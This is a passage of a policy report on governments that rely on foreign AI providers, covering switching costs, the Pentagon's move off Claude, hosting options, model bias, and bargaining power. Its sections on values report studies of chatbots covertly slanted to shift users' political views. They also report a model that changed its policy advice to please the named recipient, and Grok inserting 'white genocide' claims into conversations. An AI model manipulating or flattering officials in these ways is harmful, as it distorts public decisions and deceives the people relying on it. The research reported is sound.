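Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, by Taboga's estimate. Some customers did leave, such as the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But the four companies' closed models handled nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, so most of the fall in their share came from new work going to other models. OpenRouter is built to make switching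 easy and its customers are mostly developers, so these figures show how fast a buyer could move in favourable conditions. Nobody seems to have measured how often government departments change model.

### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

The largest known switch of model provider by a public body was at the US Department of Defense in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and refused to let a supplier set further limits. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court.

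Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only model authorised in classified settings. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, recalled telling Hegseth that the department was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", according to Fortune (2026).

A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on military networks, told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. But Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of the prompts and workflows in Maven, its intelligence and targeting software, and had to rebuild parts of that software, according to a Reuters story republished by Air Force Times (2026). Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some officials went back to Excel, while others delayed the switch, hoping the two sides would settle their dispute. Joe Saunders,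 who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, expected that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

The move went faster than that. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that Maven had switched "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department had stopped using Claude by early October, roughly a month after its deadline, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a republished BBC report.

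It is harder to say how much the department lost by switching. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company did much of the work of switching, so both had reason to call it a success. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes with Claude at home, but blamed missing features in the military's portal rather than the replacement models. The department does not appear to have published what the move cost.

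About seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a rich organisation would take to change provider on its leader's orders. A benefits office would have simpler security rules but less money and fewer engineers. The Pentagon also had several excellent American models to move to, none of which would be available to a British ministry if the American government cut it off.

### Free licences

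Suppliers can make their services cheaper to adopt without making them easier to leave. In September 2026 OpenAI offered to waive ChatGPT's usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for American federal, state, local and tribal bodies, and to halve their usage prices. The offer runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 with no minimum commitment, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). About 23 million public employees are eligible, and over a million government employees already had access under earlier agreements. OpenAI is also offering training and help with controlling spending.

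Suppose an agency gives ChatGPT to 10,000 staff. If OpenAI returned to its current list prices in January 2029, the agency would owe $1.8 million a year in licence fees, and the same usage would cost twice as much as before. By then the staff would have had 27 months to write prompts and build agents, and OpenAI would have trained many of the staff.

Low entry pricing can lead to lock-in this way, but the offer doesn't prove that OpenAI intends it. Agencies get more than two years of cheap service, know when the discount ends and can leave at any time. Anthropic's 40% discount for the same kinds of public body makes it cheaper to keep a second supplier. List prices may also be lower by 2029. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as good as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. But customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed roughly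 constant and their bills did not fall to match.

A US agency that wants the discount without becoming locked in to the provider could spend part of the saving on testing a competitor's model every year. Governments outside the United States do not qualify for the discount, but the same reasoning applies to Malta's free year of ChatGPT Plus.

### How large a price rise a buyer would accept

The effect of switching costs on price can be put in a short formula. Let *P* be a department's yearly bill, *T* the number of years it expects to need the service, *K* the one-off cost of switching, and *L* the yearly loss from using a weaker substitute. If the provider raises its price by a fraction *r*, staying costs the department an extra *r* × *P* × *T*. Leaving costs *K* + *L* × *T*. The two are equal when

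*r* = *K*/(*P* × *T*) + *L*/*P*.

Below that level the department does better to pay. The numbers that follow are invented. A department pays £10 million a year and plans four years ahead. Switching would cost £12 million, and the substitute would waste £1 million of staff time a year. Then

*r* = 12/(10 × 4) + 1/10 = 0.30 + 0.10 = 40%.

The provider could raise the bill to £14 million a year before leaving became cheaper than staying. If the department had already tested a rival on real cases, adapted its prompts and trained some staff, so that switching would cost only £2 million, the limit on the increase would fall to 0.05 + 0.10, or 15%.

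This preparation could save the department up to £2.5 million a year, or £10 million over the four years, if the provider would otherwise have charged as much as it could. It would save much less if competition was already keeping prices down, so a department shouldn't spend close to £10 million on testing unless it has good reason to fear a large price increase. Some of the work would be needed even if the department stayed. If £5 million of the original £12 million would go on retesting for the provider's own next version, leaving adds only £7 million to the department's costs and the limit is 27.5%.

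Testing does not reduce the last term. Even with no switching cost, this department would pay 10% more to keep the better model unless a better substitute became available. The formula also assumes that the rival keeps charging £10 million. During a chip shortage, every provider might raise its prices at once, and the department would gain nothing by switching.

### Which remedies work against which threats

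A government that buys AI from a foreign provider has to consider price rises, foreign orders to hand over data, and losing access to the service. A measure that works well against one of these risks can be useless against another.

| Remedy | Price rise | Foreign data order | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American suppliers, already tested | Strong | None | Strong against one company, none against a general US order |
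| Good exit terms | Strong | Slight, if the supplier deletes old data | Slight |
| American cloud with local controls | None | Partial | Slight |
| American technology run by a local company | Slight | Fairly strong | Buys time |
| Disconnected system | Slight | Strong | Buys time |
| Open-weight model on the state's own machines | Strong | Strong | Strong, with a weaker model |

Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any provider might fall behind. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In August it added Grok and ChatGPT to its general staff portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Using several providers is a good remedy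 for an American department, since its suppliers answer to its own government.

A British ministry with several American suppliers could switch if it fell out with one of them, but an American order could cut it off from them all. In late June 2026, a ministry outside the approved groups could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6, although they came from competing companies. To protect itself against such an order, the British ministry would also need a non-American supplier such as Mistral, or a model of its own.

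Exit terms have the same weakness. A contract can require a supplier to return prompts, agents and records in a form that others can read, to give months of notice before it retires a model, and to keep the old service running while a new one starts. These terms lower *K*, but they do not bind a foreign government, and a notice period does not help a department that loses access immediately.

#### Hosting at home

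Many companies sell local hosting as an answer to all three threats. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, July 2026), a Stanford study, covers the main "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, along with those of many smaller firms. It counted Nvidia's "AI factories", ready-made data centres, in 25 countries, and 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries. It found that the American products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. This rather critical conclusion is more credible because Stanford's institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google.

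The study sorts the cloud products into three tiers. In the first, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but adds controls over where data goes. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their own encryption keys, though these protect stored files better than live requests to a model. Amazon and Microsoft have both promised to fight any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an implicit admission that American law still applies.

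In the second tier, a local company runs the American technology, as S3NS does with Google's cloud in France. This arrangement is meant to leave nobody whom the US government can order to hand over the data. Amazon's European version offers weaker protection because Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, although staff living in the EU operate it.

The third consists of systems cut off from the company's worldwide network, and sometimes from the internet. The main users are defence and intelligence agencies, including Britain's intelligence agencies, which use Amazon's technology. If the provider agrees to install a model on such a system, the model can keep working after it loses its connection to its maker. It would get no new versions, and repairs could become difficult if an export order stopped the supplier from helping. The study also reports doubts about how disconnected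 some of these systems are.

None of the three does much about price. A ministry that has paid for a special data centre full of one company's equipment may have less bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal. Meinhardt and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, whose customers would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to chips from AMD or Intel. The companies' closest rivals are also American, so a customer that changes supplier usually still depends on a company subject to the US government.

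The study relies on public material, much of it from the companies, so it can compare their promises but not how their products would perform in a real dispute. It does record that OpenAI has shelved Stargate UK, its plan to run models on British computers. A department that had counted on Stargate UK to keep sensitive work under British law would have needed another plan, even though the US government had given no order.

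A government that hosts a model locally can still depend on a foreign cloud provider. Lambert describes a 2025 trial in which Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran open-weight models for 15 staff inside its own network, isolated from the public internet. The trial went well, and the main difficulty was the cost of the chips. But the network ran on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon could still have raised its prices or withdrawn the computers. The department would then have been free to move the same model to another host.

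#### Open-weight fallbacks

The main attraction of open-weight models is that a department can change hosts without changing models. By late 2025 more than 20 companies were renting out some of these models, and a department that switched between them could keep its prompts and most of its test results. Li and colleagues found that hosts differ in speed, reliability and how they handle requests, so the department would need to run some new tests. If it ran the model on its own machines, it would also be out of reach of foreign data orders and cut-offs.

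The best open-weight models are now good enough for much office work. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. It was behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a separate test of preparing memos, spreadsheets and presentations, it came second to Fable 5. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the index. The best open-weight models still trail the best American ones by some months.

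A large model is also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, so the model has to be spread over many expensive chips. In Taboga's comparison, it wrote less than half as fast as Fable 5. Moonshot itself ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers within days of the release. A department that waited for a cut-off before looking for a host could end up queuing with everyone else who had lost access.

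The invented department shows why the quality of the fallback matters. Suppose an American order removed every American model, and the best remaining one wasted £6 million of staff time a year instead of £1 million. Over four years, with switching costs of £12 million, the order would cost the department £36 million, so it would be cheaper to give in to any demand that cost less than that. Testing the fallback in advance would cut the figure to £26 million. A tested fallback that wasted only £2 million a year would cut it to £10 million.

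Governments that use the strongest open-weight models currently depend on Chinese companies for future versions. A downloaded copy running on British machines does not have to send any data to China. But if the company stopped publishing models, its users would be left with an ageing one, and a department would still have to check the model for security flaws and political censorship. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. Taboga argues that policy should treat a Chinese company's online service differently from a copy of its model that a government runs itself. This seems right, since only the online service sends officials' text to the company.

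OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Mistral publish open-weight models, and a downloaded copy of any of them would keep working if the provider cut off access. These models are generally weaker than the best Chinese ones. An office can run a small test to find out whether one is too weak for its work, by giving it some of last year's cases and asking experienced caseworkers to mark the results.

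## Whether a provider's values shape public decisions

Caseworkers who check a sample of a model's answers will catch most obvious mistakes. They may not notice that the model consistently puts one kind of fact first, because each answer looks reasonable by itself. If that tendency comes from a decision at a company in San Francisco, the company could influence public decisions in Britain without threatening anyone, and perhaps without meaning to.

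There is fairly good evidence that models differ according to who made them, and that a strongly slanted model can change what its users think. There is much less evidence that the milder slant of a commercial model changes what officials decide.

### From the training data to the official's desk

When a housing official asks a model for a brief on rent controls, the provider influences the brief through the texts it chose for training. If those texts are mostly American, the brief may rely on examples from New York. A department cannot change the training data of a closed model, but it can attach its own documents to the request, as the Cabinet Office does with Assist's library of handbooks.

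The provider also trains the model to follow written rules of conduct. Anthropic's are in its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains that the constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of operators (the organisations that build tools on Claude), and operators' instructions above users'. The Model Spec has much the same order.

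A ministry that builds its own tool on Claude is an operator, so it has some control. BISI's *Claude's New Constitution* distinguishes absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping with biological weapons, from defaults that operators can adjust within limits. The housing ministry could tell Claude to use British sources and to give the views of both landlords and tenants. It would have to negotiate for changes beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

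Anthropic wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair, according to a passage quoted in learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. But the spectrum differs between countries. A tax-funded health service is close to the centre of British politics and well to the left in America, so an answer that looks balanced in Washington might look odd in London. The rules can also change. The blogger thezvi notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not say who must approve amendments, though he thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend.

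Sometimes the model refuses a request. For example, a police analyst who asks for a summary of a seized bomb-making manual may get nothing useful. But she will at least know that something is missing, and her force can ask the provider for an exception or try another model.

An omission from a summary is hard to spot. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that a search engine returns links a user can inspect, whereas a language model returns one composed answer whose sources can be harder to see. An official who reads a model's summary of research on rent controls won't know which studies it left out.

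The omissions may depend on details that officials think harmless. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, from AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on algorithms and rights, describes small tests with prompts like those officials might write. In one, the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer and named the politician who would receive the advice. Switching from a centre-left German politician to a centre-right one reversed the model's answer about which policy the "evidence most strongly supports". Other prompts produced no such reversal. The reversal looks more like a tendency to please the reader than the provider's ideology, though that tendency can also result from training. A department can reduce the risk by leaving names out of its prompts, although some official guidance recommends including that sort of context.

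A provider can change its product after a government department has tested it. Chatbots come with standing instructions from the company. According to an article on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, these may change rapidly, and Anthropic publishes its instructions while other laboratories keep theirs private. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. Users noticed at once, but they might have missed a subtler change.

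| Provider's choice | What a department can do with a rented closed model | What it can do with its own copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Attach its own documents | Train the model further on its own documents |
| Rules of conduct | Adjust the defaults the provider allows | Replace them, with effort |
| Refusals | Ask for an exception or use another model | Train most of them away |
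| What a summary includes | Give instructions and check samples against the files | The same, or train it on its caseworkers' own summaries |
| Updates | Stay on a named version until the provider retires it | Decide when to change |

The middle column assumes that the department reaches the model through its own application. Staff who use ChatGPT or Copilot directly have less control, because the company's standing instructions and any recent changes it has made also apply.

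### Models from different countries

The best-known study of national differences is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 19 models from America, China, Europe, Russia and the Middle East to describe 3,991 political figures, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in whichever of six languages each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively or negatively the writer seemed to view the person. These plain requests for information are much closer to what an official would type than the political questionnaires used in most earlier studies.

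Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. When Buyl and colleagues compared American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese, the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably. The same model also gave different assessments in Arabic and in French.

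American models also differed from each other. Google's was more favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's was more favourable to figures who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to xAI's, which doesn't fit the companies' public reputations very well.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence about public decisions. Each model rated its own descriptions, so a model that simply gave higher ratings could appear to have written more favourably. Buyl and colleagues tested models from 2024 and did not try to establish what caused the differences. The results also may not apply to government work, because describing Snowden is a very different task from summarising somebody's disability claim.

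Later work on domestic politics points the other way. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested models on German politics and found that they leaned left, larger models more so, but it found no significant effect of a model's country of origin. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, Ricciuti (2025) had four widely used models vote in simulated elections in several European countries, and they also leaned left.

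These results are compatible, since American and Chinese models could disagree about Hong Kong and still give similar answers about German pensions. A model's origin is a serious consideration for a foreign ministry. The bigger issue for a benefits office may be that most of the available models lean the same way, so changing supplier would make little difference.

Apart from any left-right leaning, models may share a bias in favour of AI itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this bias in their recommendations and salary estimates. Officials should probably take it into account if a model suggests using more AI to clear a backlog.

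#### National versions

Providers say they will adapt their products to particular countries. When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in 2025, it offered governments a ChatGPT customised to their language and culture. Google and Anthropic have made only exploratory promises, in the agreements with Britain and Australia described earlier. None of these commitments requires a company to train a separate frontier model for one country, which would be very expensive. A national version is more likely to be the usual model with extra instructions, local documents and perhaps some additional training.

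Developers can have some success in building regional values into a model. Teuken, a small German open-weight model, was meant to reflect European values better than models centred on English. Buyl and colleagues found that in French and Spanish it was an outlier at the progressive and pluralist end of their results. Teuken is only one model and is far too weak to replace Claude, but it suggests that adaptation can change more than surface features such as spelling.

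### Washington's rules on "unbiased" AI

The US government has used its purchasing to influence the output of language models. On 23 July 2025, President Trump issued *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which orders federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's concepts. It also gives examples that would worry people of any politics, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

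The neutrality rule is looser than the title suggests. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A company can meet the rule by disclosing its standing instructions, specifications or test results, so it may not have to change the model.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December by OMB, the White House budget office, turned the president's order into contract terms. OMB told agencies to obtain each model's usage policy, technical summary and user guides, along with a way for staff to report biased answers. For more sensitive uses, agencies may also ask for the results of political bias tests, and ask about any training done abroad or any change the company made to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor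 refuses to fix a breach, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) set out the requirements in a procurement document that May. The rules exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply them there too. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless OMB renews them.

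The requirements in President Trump's order to remove "woke" AI from the US government don't bind a British department or its suppliers' British contracts. But Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) reported that they could affect the whole industry because the federal government is such a large customer. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that neutrality was unworkable and that laboratories would end up "changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment".

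Whether the order affects a benefits office in Leeds depends on how the provider complies. The office would get a different model if the provider retrained its main model, but not if it only wrote special instructions for US federal customers or disclosed more information. None of the documents cited here shows that a provider has retrained a model because of the order.

If a provider's values did shape public decisions, British public bodies would have a particular reason to check the results. Their equality duty covers race and sex, and British law recognises that a rule can discriminate even if nobody intended it to. A model trained to avoid the subject of discrimination would be poor at helping with equality assessments, but training it to raise the subject everywhere would make it worse at most other work.

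Other buyers could also copy parts of the American rules. A British department could reverse OMB's question and ask its supplier what it had changed to comply with American rules. It could also adopt OMB's suggestion that vendors update their disclosures when they add features to a model under contract, so that fewer updates go unannounced.

### Whether slanted answers change minds

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, ran an experiment that resembles a government task. They asked 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, to act as a mayor and divide money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each person drew up a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and revised it. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be liberal and others to be conservative, without telling the participants.

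Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut the share for public safety by 6.6 percentage points on average and raised the share for education by 5. Democrats who talked to the conservative one cut the share for education by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. People who recognised the bias moved about as much as people who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

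Writing assistants can have a similar effect without any discussion. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which 2,582 people wrote short essays while a model suggested how to continue their sentences. In the first experiment, the suggestions favoured standardised testing in schools, and people who received them ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Even those who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. In the second, warning some participants that the tool was biased made no difference.

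These experiments used deliberately slanted models and measured opinions soon afterwards. They show what a provider could do if it tried, but no provider is known to be doing as much to governments.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic kind of manipulation. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, but one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's view.

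The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question may have been zero. On a finer three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations on the finer scale.

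One reason for the gap is that users rarely raised topics that let the covert chatbot bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity does not explain the whole gap, because the views of users who did encounter the argument shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and those who encountered it more often did not shift further. The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. Users still rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it.

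This is reassuring about ordinary citizens, but somewhat less so about officials. The housing official has asked about rent controls, so she will read two pages on the subject instead of a passing remark. On the other hand, the conversation that moved people by 21 points was plainly meant to persuade them, and a provider that filled government briefs with such arguments would soon face questions from a select committee. The effect of a slanted brief probably lies somewhere between the two results, but neither experiment shows where.

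### What is known about officials

Officials use chatbots to think as well as to draft. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one to two hours a day using them, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Peter Kyle's released ChatGPT prompts were more mundane. He asked, for example, which podcasts he might appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI.

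AlgorithmWatch also notes that observers matched the American tariffs of April 2025 to a formula that several chatbots gave when asked how to solve trade deficits. It admits that nobody can prove the connection. The formula is simple enough that officials could have arrived at it themselves.

Studies of how officials respond to automated advice are fairly encouraging. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. They deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert and, unlike participants in an earlier part of the research, were no more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. The paper suggests that the scandal had made them more alert. Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found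 that most combined automated advice with their own judgement, some ignored it and few deferred to it. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed what they already thought.

But these studies looked at tools that give a recommendation, which an official can compare with what she knows. She can't check a summary this way when her knowledge of the case comes from it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes this problem among people writing with an opinionated assistant, who accepted only ideas they agreed with but chose from a set the assistant had already filtered. Even a caseworker who is good at resisting bad advice is in the same position when a summary leaves out a vital fact.

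*BiasLab* (2026) cites a study outside government in which people who chose job candidates with help from a racially biased AI followed its preferences up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose equally between groups.

None of these studies gave real officials a slanted language model and measured their decisions, though such a study would not be hard to run. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 143 staff of Ireland's central bank did a document task and a data task to test whether AI was useful to them. A similar trial could give two groups of caseworkers summaries of the same invented claims, with a different model writing each group's summaries, and compare how many claims each group approved.

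### Small shifts and shared errors

Even a small influence could affect many people. Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year and approves 60% of them. If it changed to a model that tends to mention a claimant's savings before mentioning her illness, and the approval rate fell to 59%, the office would refuse 1,000 more claims a year. The 1-point fall is invented. Velez and colleagues' experiment found a 1-point change in opinion, which need not produce an equal change in decisions.

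The office would have trouble noticing a fall from 60% to 59%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the office would need to compare about 38,000 decisions from before the change with 38,000 from after. Even then, a shift in who applies could explain the difference.

Errors can also do more harm when several agencies share them. Suppose 10,000 people are each entitled to help from three agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same person is

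0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If three agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of the same 10,000 applicants and their errors are independent, about 10 people are refused by all three. If the agencies use the same model and it makes the same mistakes about the same people, all three refuse the same 1,000.

Both cases produce 3,000 wrongful refusals. With independent errors, these are spread over 2,710 people, most of whom still get help from two agencies. With identical errors, fewer people are refused, but they get no help from any agency. Real agencies would fall between these extremes because they ask different questions and employ different staff. But if all three agencies shared only a fifth of their errors, about 2% of applicants would still be wrongly refused by all three, roughly twenty times the rate for independent errors.

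Using models from different companies would help only if the models made different mistakes, and they may not. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. According to a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), other leading models did the same. Most people would want this shared tendency to apply the law, but in other work the models might all overlook the same kind of evidence.

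A shared preference can also become policy without anyone choosing it. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made simulated American immigration decisions and strongly favoured highly educated specialists. Some governments want to favour such applicants, but ministers should make that choice. Policy advice could also converge. AlgorithmWatch warns that when many officials ask similar chatbots similar questions, the matching answers may look like a consensus even though nobody has weighed the alternatives.

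### Influence with and without intent

A provider could deliberately try to influence a government that uses its models, but doing so would be risky. Someone at the company would have to order it, and others would have to keep quiet. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the replies. A provider that was caught could lose business worth far more than the influence it had gained. A provider's home government might have stronger motives than the company, and the American procurement rules show that the US government cares what models say. But those rules are public and concern what American agencies buy.

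Public decisions can become uniform without anyone intending it. Many offices buy the same few models because they are good, then trust the summaries because they are usually right. No one has a motive to hide the uniformity, but nobody is responsible for looking for it either. For most public work, this seems a more likely problem than deliberate, secret influence.

Human officials are biased too. Posner and Saran's judges were swayed by something the law told them to ignore. In a second experiment discussed in *Silicon Formalism*, the judges' rulings seemed rather random. An applicant whose claim depends on which official handles it is not obviously better off than one whose claim depends on a model. A model's bias may also be easier to correct, because a better instruction can change every summary at once, whereas retraining a thousand caseworkers takes years. So a department should compare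 a model with its actual staff, not with an ideal official. But human errors vary from one official to another, so a second opinion from another person is more useful than one from the same model.

A domestic model would not be neutral either, because its developers would also make choices about training data and rules, and its government might want a say in them. Buyl and colleagues doubt that anyone can define neutrality without taking a political position, and warn that attempts to enforce it are open to abuse. They prefer openness about design choices and a variety of models, though they accept that their findings may encourage governments to support domestic models. A British model would be easier for Parliament to scrutinise, but it would not increase variety if every department had to use it.

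## Who gains power: the companies, their home government or the buying states

A minister in London who wants better terms for AI has to deal with both the company, which sets the price and the rules of use, and the US government, which can overrule the company. Each of the three can hurt the other two, but usually does itself some harm in the process. A party has the most leverage when it can do a lot of damage to the others with little harm to itself.

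### A bargain in numbers

The price-rise formula gave the most a department should pay before leaving. The price it actually pays also depends on how much its departure would hurt the supplier. In a hypothetical case, a state uses one company's model throughout its administration. If the deal ended, the state would lose £200 million a year in value, even after the fees it saved. The company would lose £50 million a year, out of revenue of £50 billion.

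The company would lose 0.1% of its revenue, while the state would lose four times as much money and have to run its services without the model. The state should therefore be willing to concede more. A standard result in bargaining theory, from the mathematician John Nash, is that two equally skilled negotiators who can pay each other will split the total gain from a deal equally. If *S* is the state's yearly loss from a breakdown and *C* is the company's, the state concedes

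*t* = (*S* − *C*)/2.

Here the concession is (200 − 50)/2, or £75 million a year, which leaves each side £125 million better off than with no deal. The company could take it as a higher price or in another form, such as a site for a data centre. Real negotiations could end differently, but the formula shows how various changes would affect the result.

| Situation (£ million a year) | State's loss, *S* | Company's loss, *C* | State concedes, *t* |
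|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 200 | 50 | 75 |
| Tested fallback that keeps £140 million of the value | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Rival supplier that is nearly as good | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| Ten such states bargaining as one | 2,000 | 500 | 750, or 75 each |
| Company can resell the computing power at once | 200 | 0 | 100 |

A negative figure means the company makes the concession. The fallback and the rival both help a great deal, but joint purchasing alone changes nothing, because the ten states together also have ten times as much to lose. Joint purchasing would help if the company could easily replace one £50 million customer but not £500 million of business.

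A bloc could also protect a single member. If all ten states promised to leave whenever the company cut off one of them, doing so would cost the company £500 million instead of £50 million. But the company might not believe the promise, because each of the other nine states would have to give up £200 million a year to protect another member. With a tested fallback, each would give up only £60 million, so the promise would be more believable.

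Now suppose the company's home government orders the cut-off. The buying state still loses £200 million and the company £50 million, but the home government loses only some tax revenue and perhaps some reputation. The buying state gains little by threatening the company, which didn't make the decision, so it needs something the home government wants.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence of what a company can do against its own government. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

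American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the mass surveillance AI made possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

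Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. His research chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested officials could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to depending on such a call.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", implying that it endangered national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, implying that national security depended on it. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply it.

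Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Several agencies stopped using Claude that day. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

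The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, which Anthropic could afford to lose. The government's leverage came from extending the penalty to other agencies and to its contractors' private business. A foreign ministry that cancelled its own contract could not impose a comparable penalty.

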